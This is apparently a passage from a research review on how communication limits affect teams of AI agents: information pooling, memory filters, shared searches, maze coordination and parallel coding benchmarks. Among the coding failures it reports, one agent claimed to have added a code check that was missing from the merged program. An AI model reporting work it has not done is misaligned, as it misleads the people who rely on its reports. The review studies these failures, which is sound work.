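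Park and colleagues also tested these limits with the weaker Qwen3-32B. On the lawsuits, it succeeded about 2% of the time with 32 tokens and 3% with 128. Its success rate was so low even with 128 tokens that the shorter limit could hardly reduce it. This is what we would expect if an agent's weakness can hide the harm a restriction does.

Restricting what participants read did much less harm. In another test on the lawsuits, GPT-5.5 participants could read only 16 tokens of new text before each message, and the coordinator's question took up all 16. Success was 82.8% when the test kept the earliest unread text, compared with 86.2% without a limit. A second version of the limit averaged 75.9%, but it exposed the same text as the first, so the difference between the two can only be chance. The coordinator still read every message in full, so the facts reached the agent that made the decision.

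Filtering out messages can even improve group decisions. In one version of the tax test, two participants had all the pivotal facts, the others had only source documents, and everyone answered at once. The uninformed participants wrote about seven times as much as the informed ones. When Park and colleagues deleted the uninformed participants' messages and asked for a new decision, the success rate rose from 21.2% to 68.9%. But they could do this only because they knew who had the facts, which would be unknown in an ordinary system.

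Imel and colleagues tested filters that can only estimate which facts to keep. They had agents state every fact, then shortened the discussion into a memory that a final decision maker read instead of the transcript. On HiddenBench, one rule kept the facts that the fewest agents had stated. With about 60% of the space needed for all the facts, Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 88.2% of the time using this rule, compared with 51.3% using a written summary.

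The rule succeeded partly because of how the tasks are built. In a hidden profile, the private facts point to the right answer and the shared facts point to a wrong one. A memory with only private facts gave 91.3% success, about 21 points more than one with all the facts, so the shared facts misled this small model even after full disclosure. A memory with only shared facts gave 5.6%.

To separate rarity from usefulness, Imel and colleagues built CrossProfile, a set of 60 decisions with 12 facts each. Five facts support the right option, three support a competitor and four are irrelevant. If each favourable fact adds one point and each unfavourable fact subtracts one, the right option leads by two points. In one decision, a hospital is choosing a scanner supplier. One supplier took nine days to answer urgent repair calls, which counts against it. Its clean safety record is true but favours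 the wrong choice. Each of the three groups of facts can be shared or private, which gives eight versions of every decision and 480 tasks in total.

The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's success with different memories. In the two middle columns, the irrelevant facts are private.

| What the memory keeps first | Helpful facts private, misleading facts shared | Helpful facts shared, misleading facts private | Average of all eight versions |
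|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that the fewest agents stated | 96.7% | 22.2% | 64.0% |
| Facts that came up first | 26.1% | 96.1% | 61.0% |
| Facts relevant to the decision | 74.4% | 67.2% | 72.6% |
| Facts picked at random | 53.9% | 76.1% | 64.5% |
| All facts, with no limit | 54.4% | 91.1% | 73.1% |

On average, keeping rare facts worked no better than picking facts at random. It succeeded on hidden profiles because it matched how those tasks are built. Keeping relevant facts was safer, but it let misleading facts back in, since they are relevant too. Even with a perfect list of relevant facts, this filter scored 23 points lower than the rare-facts rule in the hidden-profile version. Under any of these rules, success depended mostly on whether the remaining facts favoured the right option.

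The way a shared memory presents facts can also harm decisions. Each line of the memory listed the agents that had stated the fact, and the decision maker gave more weight to facts with many names beside them. The names added no evidence, since the researchers had given the same fact to several agents. When the memory contained every fact, removing the names raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score in the hidden-profile version from 72.8% to 97.2%.

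When agents discussed HiddenBench tasks freely, no memory rule was detectably better than another, because the agents left out most of the facts that a good rule might have kept. When Llama agents were told to state their evidence first, they succeeded 57.1% of the time with a rule that kept rare facts and 22.9% of the time with one that kept the earliest facts.

Mansuri and colleagues imposed a different restriction, on dissent. In their mathematical model, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides its disagreement with probability c. If it does, it adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability a. Let γ be the net rate at which agents correct themselves after seeing dissent. When almost everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the small share of agents that privately have the right answer by

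1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

That share grows only if c is less than γ / (γ + a). For example, with γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the team can recover if agents hide less than about 55% of their disagreements.

The researchers then fixed c in discussions among real models. Making agents hide every disagreement nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion. Making them state every disagreement helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models, including Google's newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public as in private. Blocking dissent can therefore harm a team even when lifting restrictions on an open discussion would appear to bring no benefit.

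Free discussion on HiddenBench went poorly but still helped, raising GPT-4.1's score on the three original tasks from 0.8% to 23.3%. A ban on messages would have prevented that improvement, and it would prevent a much larger one under the exchange-then-decide protocol. The case for restoring access is therefore stronger once agents have learned to disclose their facts.

A direct test would have every agent disclose its facts, but delete one private fact at a time before the others could read it. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a HiddenBench task that would suit this test. Four agents must choose a refuge after a chemical spill. The shared facts favour Maple Lodge, but one agent knows that the road there has washed out. A second knows that another refuge lies in the path of the toxic cloud, and a third knows that only Cedar Station has working communications. The fourth has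 no private fact. Deleting the fourth agent's message should not harm the team's decision, while deleting the fact about the road could lead the team to choose Maple Lodge.

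## Does contact help agents that each search part of a space?

In a hidden profile task, every agent has its facts from the start. Agents that explore a map or look things up have to find their facts first, so a message can change where another agent looks next as well as what the team decides. When one agent's findings can affect another's search, cutting contact may slow the team down or even keep it from finding the answer. Otherwise, the agents lose little by working separately and reporting at the end.

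Experiments in which agents each search part of a space most strongly support the view that agents make poor use of their communication channels. The only experiment that directly tested the effect of letting agents exchange messages also supports the view that a few well-chosen messages provide most of the benefit.

### Independent and dependent searches

Suppose a user wants the names of everyone on the boards of 30 companies. A coordinator gives ten companies to each of three subagents, which each do part of the job and report back. The searches are independent, because knowing who is on one company's board does not help a subagent look up another's. The subagents finish in the time of ten lookups instead of 30, and the coordinator combines their lists. If each subagent also told the other two about every company it finished, the team would send 60 more messages, but the searches would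 be the same.

Suppose a scooter battery caught fire, and the user wants to know which of 60 suppliers delivered it. One subagent reads recall notices. Another checks the suppliers' delivery records one by one for the battery's serial number, and has time for 20 lookups. After the second subagent has done two lookups, the first learns which factory made the battery and that only three suppliers buy from it. If the first passes this on at once, the second needs at most three more lookups. If they cannot communicate, the second has a one-in-three chance of finding the supplier before its time runs out.

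A coordinator can repair the damage by ordering another search after both subagents have reported, but the team then needs the time of up to 23 lookups instead of five. The repair also works only if the first subagent's report names the factory. A subagent asked why the scooter was recalled might leave the factory out, since it matters only to another agent's search.

Some searches cannot run side by side at all, as in the earlier question about the boss of George's friend.

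### Research systems that keep their searchers apart

Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (June 2025) describes a system suited to independent searches. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, each with its own context window (the text a model can read at one time). Anthropic describes search as a form of compression, in which the subagents explore different aspects of a question and condense what they find for the lead agent. The subagents do not read each other's work.

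On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. Anthropic says the system is especially good at questions with several independent directions, such as a search for company board members.

This comparison shows that dividing the work helps, but not that keeping the subagents apart does. Some of the gain may come from extra computation. According to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, the system uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and token use alone explains 80% of the variation in performance. To test isolation, Anthropic would have to compare the same subagents with and without a channel to each other, using the same token budget.

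ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* describes the design as less effective for tightly interdependent tasks such as coding. In early 2026 Anthropic released agent teams, an experimental feature of its coding tool Claude Code. The agents in a team still have separate context windows but can message each other directly through a mailbox, according to the guide *Agent Teams* (2026). Schmid (2026), in *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, writes that direct messages between agents used to be too fragile but that better models have made them practical.

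However, Anthropic has not made contact between agents the default. Its *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work and watch where it performs poorly.

### A search game with messages switched on

In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much contact helps agents search. In their game, four to eight agents explore a grid, collect resources and carry them to warehouses within a limited number of rounds. Each agent sees only the cells around it and carries one type of resource at a time. It can message other agents individually, and they read the message in the next round.

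The searches are partly dependent. An agent that finds resources or a warehouse can save another agent a long walk, but each agent can also score without help.

The table gives each team's score as a percentage of a reference score for the map. All these agents kept a memory of what they had seen. In the last two columns, agents first decided whether a message was worth sending and then picked the recipient. The fixed format had fields for the agent's state, observations and plans.

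| Model | No messages | Random recipient | Chosen messages | Chosen messages, fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25.8 | 26.3 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.1 | 54.2 | 59.0 | 60.1 |
| Qwen-Plus | 53.4 | 53.2 | 59.8 | 62.1 |
| Average | 45.0 | 46.9 | 51.6 | 53.3 |

Messages to random colleagues raised the average score by only 1.9 points, while chosen messages in a fixed format raised it by 8.3 and used 48% to 64% fewer tokens. So these agents did need contact, but they gained more from it when they sent less. The scores do not show how much more the teams could have gained if every agent had known the whole map.

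For some models, an agent's own memory helped more than messages from other agents. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 18.6 without memory or messages, and memory alone raised its score to 50.1. For GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the best messages helped more than memory did.

A fixed message format also helped in the other two MASBench tasks, where agents could always send each other messages. In one task, two agents each held part of the evidence for a question. When they had to label their messages as requests, evidence or answers, all five models improved, by 0.8 to 7.4 points, and used 45% to 73% fewer tokens.

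In the other task, five agents looked for a 20-minute meeting slot without revealing their full calendars. Agents with memory succeeded 2% to 40% of the time, depending on the model, and 42% to 63.5% of the time when they followed a procedure of searching, proposing and voting. Two of the four models used more tokens with the procedure than without it.

### Merging two halves of a maze

Agents that can each see only part of a map may need each other for every step. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents a six-by-six maze in which about 30% of the cells were walls. Each agent received a copy with a random half of the cells hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents could talk freely for up to 50 turns but had to agree on every move. Another model then extracted their route from the transcript, and a program checked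 it under many possible coordinate systems.

For comparison, a single agent received either the complete maze or both half-hidden copies. About half of the 32 models solved the complete maze almost every time. About a third did clearly worse with the two half-hidden copies, so merging the maps was hard for them even without a partner. Nearly all did worse again when they had to work with another instance of the same model.

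The table gives results for some of these pairs. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the team stops *b* steps from the goal, its progress is (*a* − *b*) / *a*. A team that stops two steps from the goal on an eight-step route has a progress of 0.75.

| Both agents | Reached the goal | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Grok-3-mini | 82% | 0.90 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 74% | 0.84 |
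| o3 | 66% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 0.48 |
| Grok-3 | 13% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1% | 0.39 |

A few of the failures were scoring errors. GPT-5 sometimes used a notation that the checking program did not recognize, and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes split up to explore, which the program counted as a failure. The prompt told agents to hurry because the game was timed, which may have discouraged them from describing their maps in full.

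The limits on communication do not explain the gap, since conversations typically ended after 20 to 40 short messages and few failures came from running out of turns. Many agents never made sure that they were talking about the same thing. In one conversation between two Grok-3 agents, one gave the row first and the other gave the column first, so (1,2) meant a different cell to each. Neither noticed, because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) look the same either way.

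Many smaller models never shared their maps and instead asked about nearby cells as they went. In a sample of conversations across 53 pairings, teams that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75 for progress, compared with 0.47 for teams that planned step by step. Teams also tended to get further when they agreed on the start and goal and merged their maps. These are correlations, so they do not prove that sharing maps caused the better results.

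Changing which model speaks first gives stronger evidence. When o3 opened the conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair reached the goal 52% of the time, compared with 31% when GPT-4.1-mini opened it. The second rate was lower partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's style instead of setting out the whole map.

Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the opening message before a second GPT-4.1-mini agent took its place. This greatly improved the weaker model's results. In that message, o3 set up a coordinate system, described its half of the maze and asked for the missing cells. It could not give the solution because it had seen only that half. The longer the weaker agents had already talked, the less it helped to bring in o3.

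One good message therefore made the rest of the conversation more useful. But the agents still had to exchange many more messages to finish the maze, so the result fits better with the view that agents waste their channels than with the view that a few messages are enough.

Shi and colleagues tested much shorter messages on the same kind of maze. When GPT-5.4-nano agents received their partner's full replies, they solved almost none of the mazes, although the model solved more than 85% when it could see the whole maze. The agents did better when each sent only its probabilities for the next move, corrected as described earlier.

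However, the correction program had learned its corrections from 100 other mazes. With the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right, the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced every preference for up or left with even odds of down and right did about as well as the learned corrections. Much of the improvement therefore came from knowing how these mazes were laid out, which neither agent had learned from the other. For GPT-5, the learned corrections did slightly better than the crude rule after several rounds, so some of that gain may have come from better communication.

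### How discussion can hide the cost of splitting facts

Agents that combine partial information also check each other's reasoning, which can offset some of the loss from splitting facts among them. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately. Three agents had to divide as many as ten tasks among themselves. Each knew its own resources, such as time, and part of the team's shared resources. One agent made the final decision. The table gives the value of the chosen plan as a percentage of the best possible value, with zero for plans that broke a limit. These agents had no mathematical tools.

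| Model | Split facts, discussion | All facts, one agent, no discussion | All facts, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

Among teams that discussed the problem, splitting the facts lowered scores by 5 to 34 points. Among agents that had all the facts, discussion raised scores by 4 to 21 points. The usual communication gap compares the first two columns, so it combines these two effects. For GLM-4.7, splitting the facts lowered the score by 19.4 points and discussion raised it by 21.0, so the team scored slightly higher than one agent with all the facts. With the communication gap alone, a reader would miss the loss from splitting the facts.

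In one case, a single agent with all the facts calculated that a set of tasks would take seven units of a worker's time when the worker had only six, but assigned them anyway. In the team, that worker rejected a proposal that exceeded its limits.

In a simpler task, two agents planned a menu. Each knew roughly half of the ingredients and one guest's preferences. GPT-5.1 scored 96.7 as a single agent with all the facts and 95.6 when they were split between two agents. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 94.6 to 12.1. Both models had the same channel and up to six rounds of discussion, so the weaker model's loss came mainly from how it used them. Agents with split facts could always communicate, so these results don't show how much worse the teams would have done without contact.

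### Contact with neighbours only

Agents in the earlier experiments could reach every colleague, at least one at a time. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) instead placed 4, 8 or 16 agents in networks where each could message only its neighbours. Each agent knew its neighbours' names and the size of the team, and had to learn anything else through messages. The team succeeded only if every agent's final answer was consistent with the others'.

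| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents name the same number, 0 or 1 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Exactly one agent says that it is the leader | 89% | 96% | 86% |
| Neighbours pair up until no two unpaired agents are neighbours | 75% | 55% | 12% |
| Agents pick coordinators so that every link has one at an end, with none to spare | 73% | 40% | 22% |
| Agents choose groups so that no neighbours share one | 62% | 58% | 5% |

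The high scores on the first task are weak evidence of good communication. Any number is accepted as long as all agents name it, and agents running on the same model may tend to pick the same one without communicating.

Agents must communicate to choose a leader. They could agree, for example, that the leader is whoever's name comes first alphabetically, but each would still have to find out whether another agent has an earlier name. If the two most distant agents are D links apart, a name takes D rounds to travel between them. Grötschla and colleagues allowed 2D + 1 rounds, which is nine for five agents in a line, so the agents had time to pass on every name.

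In the transcripts, some teams agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, agents assumed a strategy without telling their neighbours, or accepted false information about the network. More rounds might have helped the late teams, but would not have made agents tell their neighbours what strategy they had assumed.

Larger networks did much worse. With 100 agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell to nearly zero on all five tasks, a decline similar to the one in *Silo-Bench*. The strict scoring probably accounts for part of the decline. If each agent independently had a 97% chance of giving a suitable answer, a team of 16 would succeed 61% of the time and a team of 100 only 5%.

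These scores cannot show how much harm the missing links did, because in three of the tasks the network also defines the puzzle. An extra link between two agents would let them talk, but it would also forbid them from joining the same group. To measure the harm done by restricting communication, an experimenter would have to keep the puzzle the same and let agents message others who are not their neighbours in it.

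## What do coding agents lack when their changes conflict?

Two agents that change the same program can each do their own job correctly and still break the program when someone combines their changes. This differs from two agents searching the same map without contact, which may waste time on the same ground but don't undo each other's work.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two developers ask different coding agents to change how a program sorts a list. One developer wants the sort to ignore capitalization, and the other wants it to be in descending order. Both agents rewrite the same line, and each new version works by itself. The program needs a single line that does both, but neither agent knows about the other request.

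Parallel coding is therefore an information-pooling task. Each agent's requirement is a private fact, and the merged program has to satisfy both requirements. The agents also create private facts as they work. An agent that writes a function chooses its name, inputs and output format, and any agent whose code calls that function has to assume the same ones. Nobody can share these facts at the start because they don't exist until an agent chooses them.

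Developers usually combine changes with Git, a program that tracks the files in a project. If two agents edit different parts of a file, Git can merge their changes automatically. If they edit the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, which a person or another program has to resolve. But Git compares only text. If one agent's function returns a list and the other agent's code treats the result as a dictionary, the changes may merge without a conflict but fail to work together.

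### Pairs of agents in CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had one feature to add, could not see its partner's feature, and worked on its own copy of the project. For every task, the researchers had written a joint solution that passed all the tests, so the two features were always compatible. In 77.3% of tasks, however, the researchers' separate solutions to the two features conflicted.

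The agents knew they had a partner and could message each other at any time. A message appeared in the recipient's next prompt. When both had finished, a program merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implemented both features. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Share of solved tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
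| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 27% |
| All five | 1,039 | 558 | 46% |

This loss is best summarized as "nearly half", though Khatua and colleagues give three figures for it: 30% on average in the abstract, about 50% for GPT-5 and Claude in the introduction, and 41% across all the models in an appendix. The counts give 44% for GPT-5 and Claude together, so the introduction rounds up a little. The 41% figure weights every difficulty level equally. The 30% figure does not match the counts either as a relative loss or as a drop in percentage points, which averages about 15.

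The weakest model lost only 11 tasks when the work was split, but it could solve only 41 alone, so its weakness may again have hidden part of the harm.

In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought its own feature, some decline was inevitable, because more features had to work. A pair that succeeds 68.6% of the time gets each feature right about 83% of the time, assuming that the features succeed or fail independently. At that rate, teams of three would succeed 57% of the time and teams of four 47%. The actual success rates were lower, so the extra agents probably also made it harder to fit the work together. However, all 46 tasks came from just three sets of features, and the high success rate for pairs suggests that the tasks were easy.

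### What happened without messages

Khatua and colleagues then removed the messaging tool. They counted successes after an ordinary Git merge, and again after trying to repair any conflicts. To repair a conflict, they first kept both agents' lines. If that didn't work, they used a small model trained to resolve simple conflicts.

| Model | Ordinary merge, no messages | Ordinary merge, messages | After repair, no messages | After repair, messages |
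|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 6.9% | 6.8% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Average | 8.6% | 10.7% | 17.6% | 17.1% |

Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models. With an ordinary merge, messages also helped GPT-5 and Claude pairs succeed more often. But the repair step removed this advantage, and messages did not significantly change any model's final success. The agents spent up to 20% of their actions on communication, largely to prevent conflicts that a simple program could often fix afterwards.

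This is a direct test of a restriction on an information-pooling task, and closing the channel did no measurable harm. Better messages could still have helped, since the agents solved only about half as many tasks as a single agent that knew both features.

### Agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build

Khatua and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing spatial coordination (agreeing who edits which lines) from semantic coordination (agreeing how the code should behave). Their agents were fairly good at spatial coordination. Pairs that began with a plan had merge conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for other pairs, and pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned specific line numbers more often.

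One task shows how a pair can do well at one and fail at the other. Both agents had to change a function that sorts items into groups in Jinja, a Python tool for generating text such as web pages. One agent had to add an option called case_sensitive, off by default, which determines whether "CA" and "ca" go into separate groups. The other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options had to go into the same line of code, which lists the function's inputs.

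The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which lines. To avoid a merge conflict, the second agent planned to include both options in its version. It wrote in its status message that case_sensitive was on by default. The first agent had mentioned the right default, but neither agent pointed out the contradiction, and the task failed.

Khatua and colleagues argue that one message stating the exact default would have prevented this mistake. That may be too optimistic, because the conversation already contained both the correct value and the wrong one. The agents could have caught the mistake by comparing them.

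The prompt may also have led the agents to focus on line numbers. Khatua and colleagues instructed them to prevent merge conflicts, name exact files and lines, divide each file into sections that did not overlap, and share their approach early with specific line ranges. The researchers had added these instructions because earlier versions of the prompt led to vague messages and overlapping edits. Telling each agent to forward its whole requirement might have produced more useful conversations, but the researchers did not report testing this.

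They also read 50 failed attempts to find the underlying causes:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it were not.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, or made a promise that its partner had no way to check.
- In 26%, the agents did not exchange the information they needed, for example because one ignored a direct question.

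A lack of messages was the main problem in about a quarter of these failures. In one failure of another kind, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner could not have known, because the two agents worked on separate copies. A message that included the code would have been easier to check than a description of it. These percentages rest on the researchers' judgement of a small sample. The same is true of many such classifications, including parts of MAST, a taxonomy of failures in agent teams whose examples include coding.

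CooperBench never tested paired agents that had been given each other's requirements, so its results cannot show how much of the loss came from not knowing those requirements.

### Contradictory and complementary tasks

Mediratta and colleagues made that comparison with the ParallACT benchmark. They took real programming tasks and wrote a second requirement for each, as if another developer had made a separate request. By default, neither agent is told that the other exists. The benchmark has 155 tasks of two kinds.

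In a contradictory task, the two requirements lead to conflicting changes in the same code, although one piece of code could satisfy both. The researchers checked that each requirement had a correct solution, that an automatic merge of the two solutions failed the tests, and that a joint solution passed them.

One contradictory task involves a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that checks whether a piece of text is a valid variable name. One requirement is to make the check stricter, so that it rejects accented letters and reserved words such as "True". The other is to add an option to accept names with dots, such as "foo.bar", if every part is valid. One agent therefore replaces the function's body, while the other adds an option to the old body. The joint solution splits the text at the dots and applies the stricter check to each part.

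In a complementary task, the requirements concern different pieces of code that have to work together. For example, one task involves Vuls, a program that looks up known security flaws in network devices. One requirement is to recognize FortiSwitch devices and produce a standard name for the hardware. The other is to read that hardware name and choose the right names for the device's software. The second change has no hardware name to read until the first is made, and Vuls gives the software the wrong name if only the first is made.

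When Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on the Vuls task without knowing about each other, the agent responsible for the software names also built the hardware name. Its changes conflicted with its partner's, and keeping both would have listed the hardware twice. In this case, telling the agents about each other was enough for them to succeed.

### How Claude Opus 4.8 did in each arrangement

The researchers tested Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. When agents worked in parallel, they tried three ways of merging the agents' changes, including having a model resolve conflicts, and counted the task as a success if any merged version passed the tests. In the table, cost is token use weighted by price, as a multiple of the single agent's on the same kind of task.

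| Arrangement | Contradictory | Cost | Complementary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, aware but with no channel | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Parallel, free messages in a shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, synchronization in a shared file | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
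| Parallel, synchronization through inboxes | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Parallel, messages plus the partner's requirement | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |
| One handoff | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two turns each | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |

With free messages, agents could write anything at any time. With synchronization, they had to announce each planned change and settle any disagreement with their partner before continuing. In a handoff, one agent finishes its work and another continues from the resulting code.

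Agents that worked in parallel without knowing about each other programmed as well as a single agent. On the contradictory tasks, both of their solutions passed their own tests 62% of the time, the same rate at which a single agent solved the whole task. But the merged program passed both sets of tests only 16% of the time. When the agents could run their own tests as they worked, each agent's success rate rose to 98%, but the merged program still passed only 38% of the time. A single agent with both requirements and all the tests succeeded 98% of the time.

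Knowing that they had a partner did not help agents significantly, since they still didn't know the partner's goal. Messages helped somewhat more, but the samples are so small that one contradictory task changes the result by two percentage points. On the contradictory tasks, agents that synchronized through inboxes did significantly better than agents unaware of a partner, at almost twice the cost.

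Three other models gave similar results. Mediratta and colleagues ran Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash in two coding tools on all 155 tasks. On average, single agents solved 60% of the contradictory tasks, unaware pairs 19%, and pairs with messages or synchronization between 23% and 28%. Pairs solved 48% when each agent also had its partner's requirement.

### Why a channel helped less than the requirement

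On the contradictory tasks, giving Opus agents their partner's requirement raised success far more than giving them a communication channel. The requirement is usually a few sentences long, and an agent could have copied it into a message, so limited channel capacity cannot explain the difference.

Timing was part of the problem. Most agents sent a message before they started editing, but only 21% to 23% of messages reached the recipient before its first edit, and about a third were never opened. Agents had to check for messages themselves and did so mainly at the start and end of their work. By the time they read a message, they had often written code that they would have had to change. When the researchers put the partner's requirement in the prompt, every agent had it before making any decisions.

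Late reading cannot be the whole explanation, because messages in CooperBench arrived automatically and still did not improve final success. In ParallACT, agents discussed the code that both had to change in 88% of conversations about contradictory tasks, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement about names, inputs or who would edit what. Yet their success rate was only 20% to 32%.

Some pairs agreed on a correct design but then wrote code that would not merge. For example, a different variable name or line order was enough to cause a conflict. In other pairs, each agent left the combined code to its partner, or both avoided the disputed code.

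These failures suggest that agents with contradictory tasks need to decide who will write the joint code. When agents had each other's requirements, they made one agent responsible for the disputed code in 85% of conversations about contradictory tasks, and merge conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%. Runs in which the agents named an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. This is a correlation, and easier tasks may also be easier to divide. But naming an owner plausibly helps, because an agent can write code that satisfies both requirements only if it knows both and expects its partner to leave that code alone.

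The comparison does not fully isolate the value of knowing the partner's requirement. Agents that received it were also told to communicate and solve both problems together, while the other agents were responsible only for their own. In 15% of conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew, which is close to having a single agent with both requirements. To separate these effects, an experimenter could give each agent its partner's requirement without letting the agents communicate, or have a program forward the requirement without any new instructions.

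On the Ansible task, Opus agents failed in every parallel arrangement, even when they had each other's full requirements. A single agent with both requirements solved the task, and so did agents that took turns.

On the complementary tasks, by contrast, a channel raised success from 57% to between 63% and 77%, depending on its design, and adding the partner's requirement raised it to 83%. The gap between the best channel and the requirement was only two tasks out of 35. The three other models followed the same pattern. Unaware pairs averaged 53%, pairs with a channel averaged 61% to 66%, and pairs with each other's requirements averaged 71%.

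A channel was probably more useful on complementary tasks because the agents often needed only a small piece of information. In 53% of the failures on these tasks, the changes merged without a conflict, but the two halves used different names, inputs or data formats. One short message can prevent such a mismatch if it arrives early enough. Contradictory tasks require more than agreeing on a name, because the agents need to combine two sets of behaviour in the same lines of code.

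The results partly support each of the three views of restriction. Unaware agents did badly because they lacked information, as the first view predicts. Agents with an open channel often failed to send, read or use that information in time, as the second view predicts. Each agent's requirement would make a good first message, which supports the third view, but only if the recipient reads it before starting and the two agents agree on who will write the shared code.

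### Handoffs and the effect of edit history

A single handoff was the cheapest way to recover most of the lost performance. On the contradictory tasks, it raised Opus's success rate from 16% to 54%. The arrangement with messages and both requirements did only slightly better and cost more than twice as much. On the complementary tasks, the increase from 57% to 77% was not quite statistically significant.

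The agents in a handoff exchanged no messages, and the second agent never saw the first one's requirement. But it could read the finished code, which shows what the first agent decided about names, inputs and behaviour. The second agent can also run the code, which makes it more reliable than a promise. In the Ansible task, the second agent started from the stricter version of the function and added the option for dotted names.

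The main danger is that the second agent deletes the first agent's work. Mediratta and colleagues counted a handoff as an overwrite if the second agent deleted at least half the lines the first had added. Overwrites occurred in 23% of handoffs on contradictory tasks and 5% on complementary ones. On the contradictory tasks, the first agent's requirement was still met in 37% of runs with an overwrite and 73% of runs without one.

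When the researchers gave some agents a record of the earlier agent's edits, overwrites doubled from 15% to 30% of handoffs. The researchers had expected the record to help agents preserve more of each other's work. When agents with the record took several turns, the share of runs in which one agent deleted its partner's lines and the partner put them back also rose, from 15% to 39%.

According to the transcripts, agents without the history often treated the existing code as part of the program and built on it. Agents with the history could see that someone had just changed the code. They compared the changes with their own requirement and often concluded that a previous attempt at the same task had gone wrong. The history also made it easier for them to restore their own earlier versions.

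The extra overwriting had little effect on success. After one handoff, Opus's success on contradictory tasks was 50% with the history and 54% without it, and on complementary tasks it was 77% either way. Still, the experiment shows that extra information can mislead an agent when it lacks context. The history showed what had changed and which agent had changed it, but not what the developer had asked for. None of the handoffs included the first agent's requirement, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sentence explaining the purpose of the edits would have prevented the extra overwriting.

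Giving each agent a second turn cost much more and did not significantly improve success. Handoffs also become slow in large teams. With 100 agents, the last would have to wait for the other 99 to finish, which removes the benefit of working in parallel.

### Cognition's case for sharing the full context

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued for sequential work before either benchmark existed. Its co-founder Walden Yan published the post *Don't Build Multi-Agents* in June 2025. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes the post's two principles. The first is that agents should share their full traces, the complete record of what they have read and done, and not just individual messages. The second is that every action involves unstated decisions, so agents that act separately will make decisions that conflict.

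Yan's standard example, in *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), is building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. A main agent asks one subagent to build the background and another to build the bird, and each has only the main agent's instructions to work from. The first produces a background that looks like a Mario game, and the second makes a bird that belongs in a different game.

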